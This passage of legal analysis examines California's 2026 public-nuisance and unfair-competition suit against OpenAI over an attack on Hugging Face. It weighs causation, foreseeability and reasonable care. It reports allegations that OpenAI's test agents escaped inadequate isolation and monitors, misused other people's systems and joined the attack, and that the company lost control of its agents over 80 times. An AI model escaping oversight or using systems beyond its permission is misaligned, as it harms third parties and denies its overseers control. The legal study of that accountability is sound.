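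Hu and colleagues refer to another European rule, the presumption of fault in the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so it never became law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a 31-page suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the title of the attorney general's filing, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, lists penalties and court orders instead.

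The state attributes the attack, in the complaint's introduction, to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These phrases combine causation with foreseeability and do not specify a legal test for either. If the relevant conduct is how OpenAI ran the tests, the natural counterfactual is the same tests with secure isolation and working monitors. The agents' reasons for joining the attack then matter much less than they did to the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, because secure isolation would have contained the agents whatever their motives.

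In public nuisance cases, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, the state can obtain civil penalties for an unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice without proving that it caused anyone a loss. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards could therefore succeed even if the state failed to prove what caused the attack.

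The important allegation for foreseeability is that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. A company that ignored the signs knew of the danger, while one that missed them may be at fault only because it should have known. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That figure is weaker evidence of what was foreseeable in July, because OpenAI and others identified some of the incidents only after the attack. The state would have to show which incidents OpenAI knew about, or should have noticed, beforehand.

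The state may have trouble getting the evidence. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says its efforts to understand the problem have been extensive and transparent, and objects that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That objection could help the state, since a danger known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. It could also help OpenAI if its precautions matched those of other laboratories, because courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive evidence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugboats did not carry radios.
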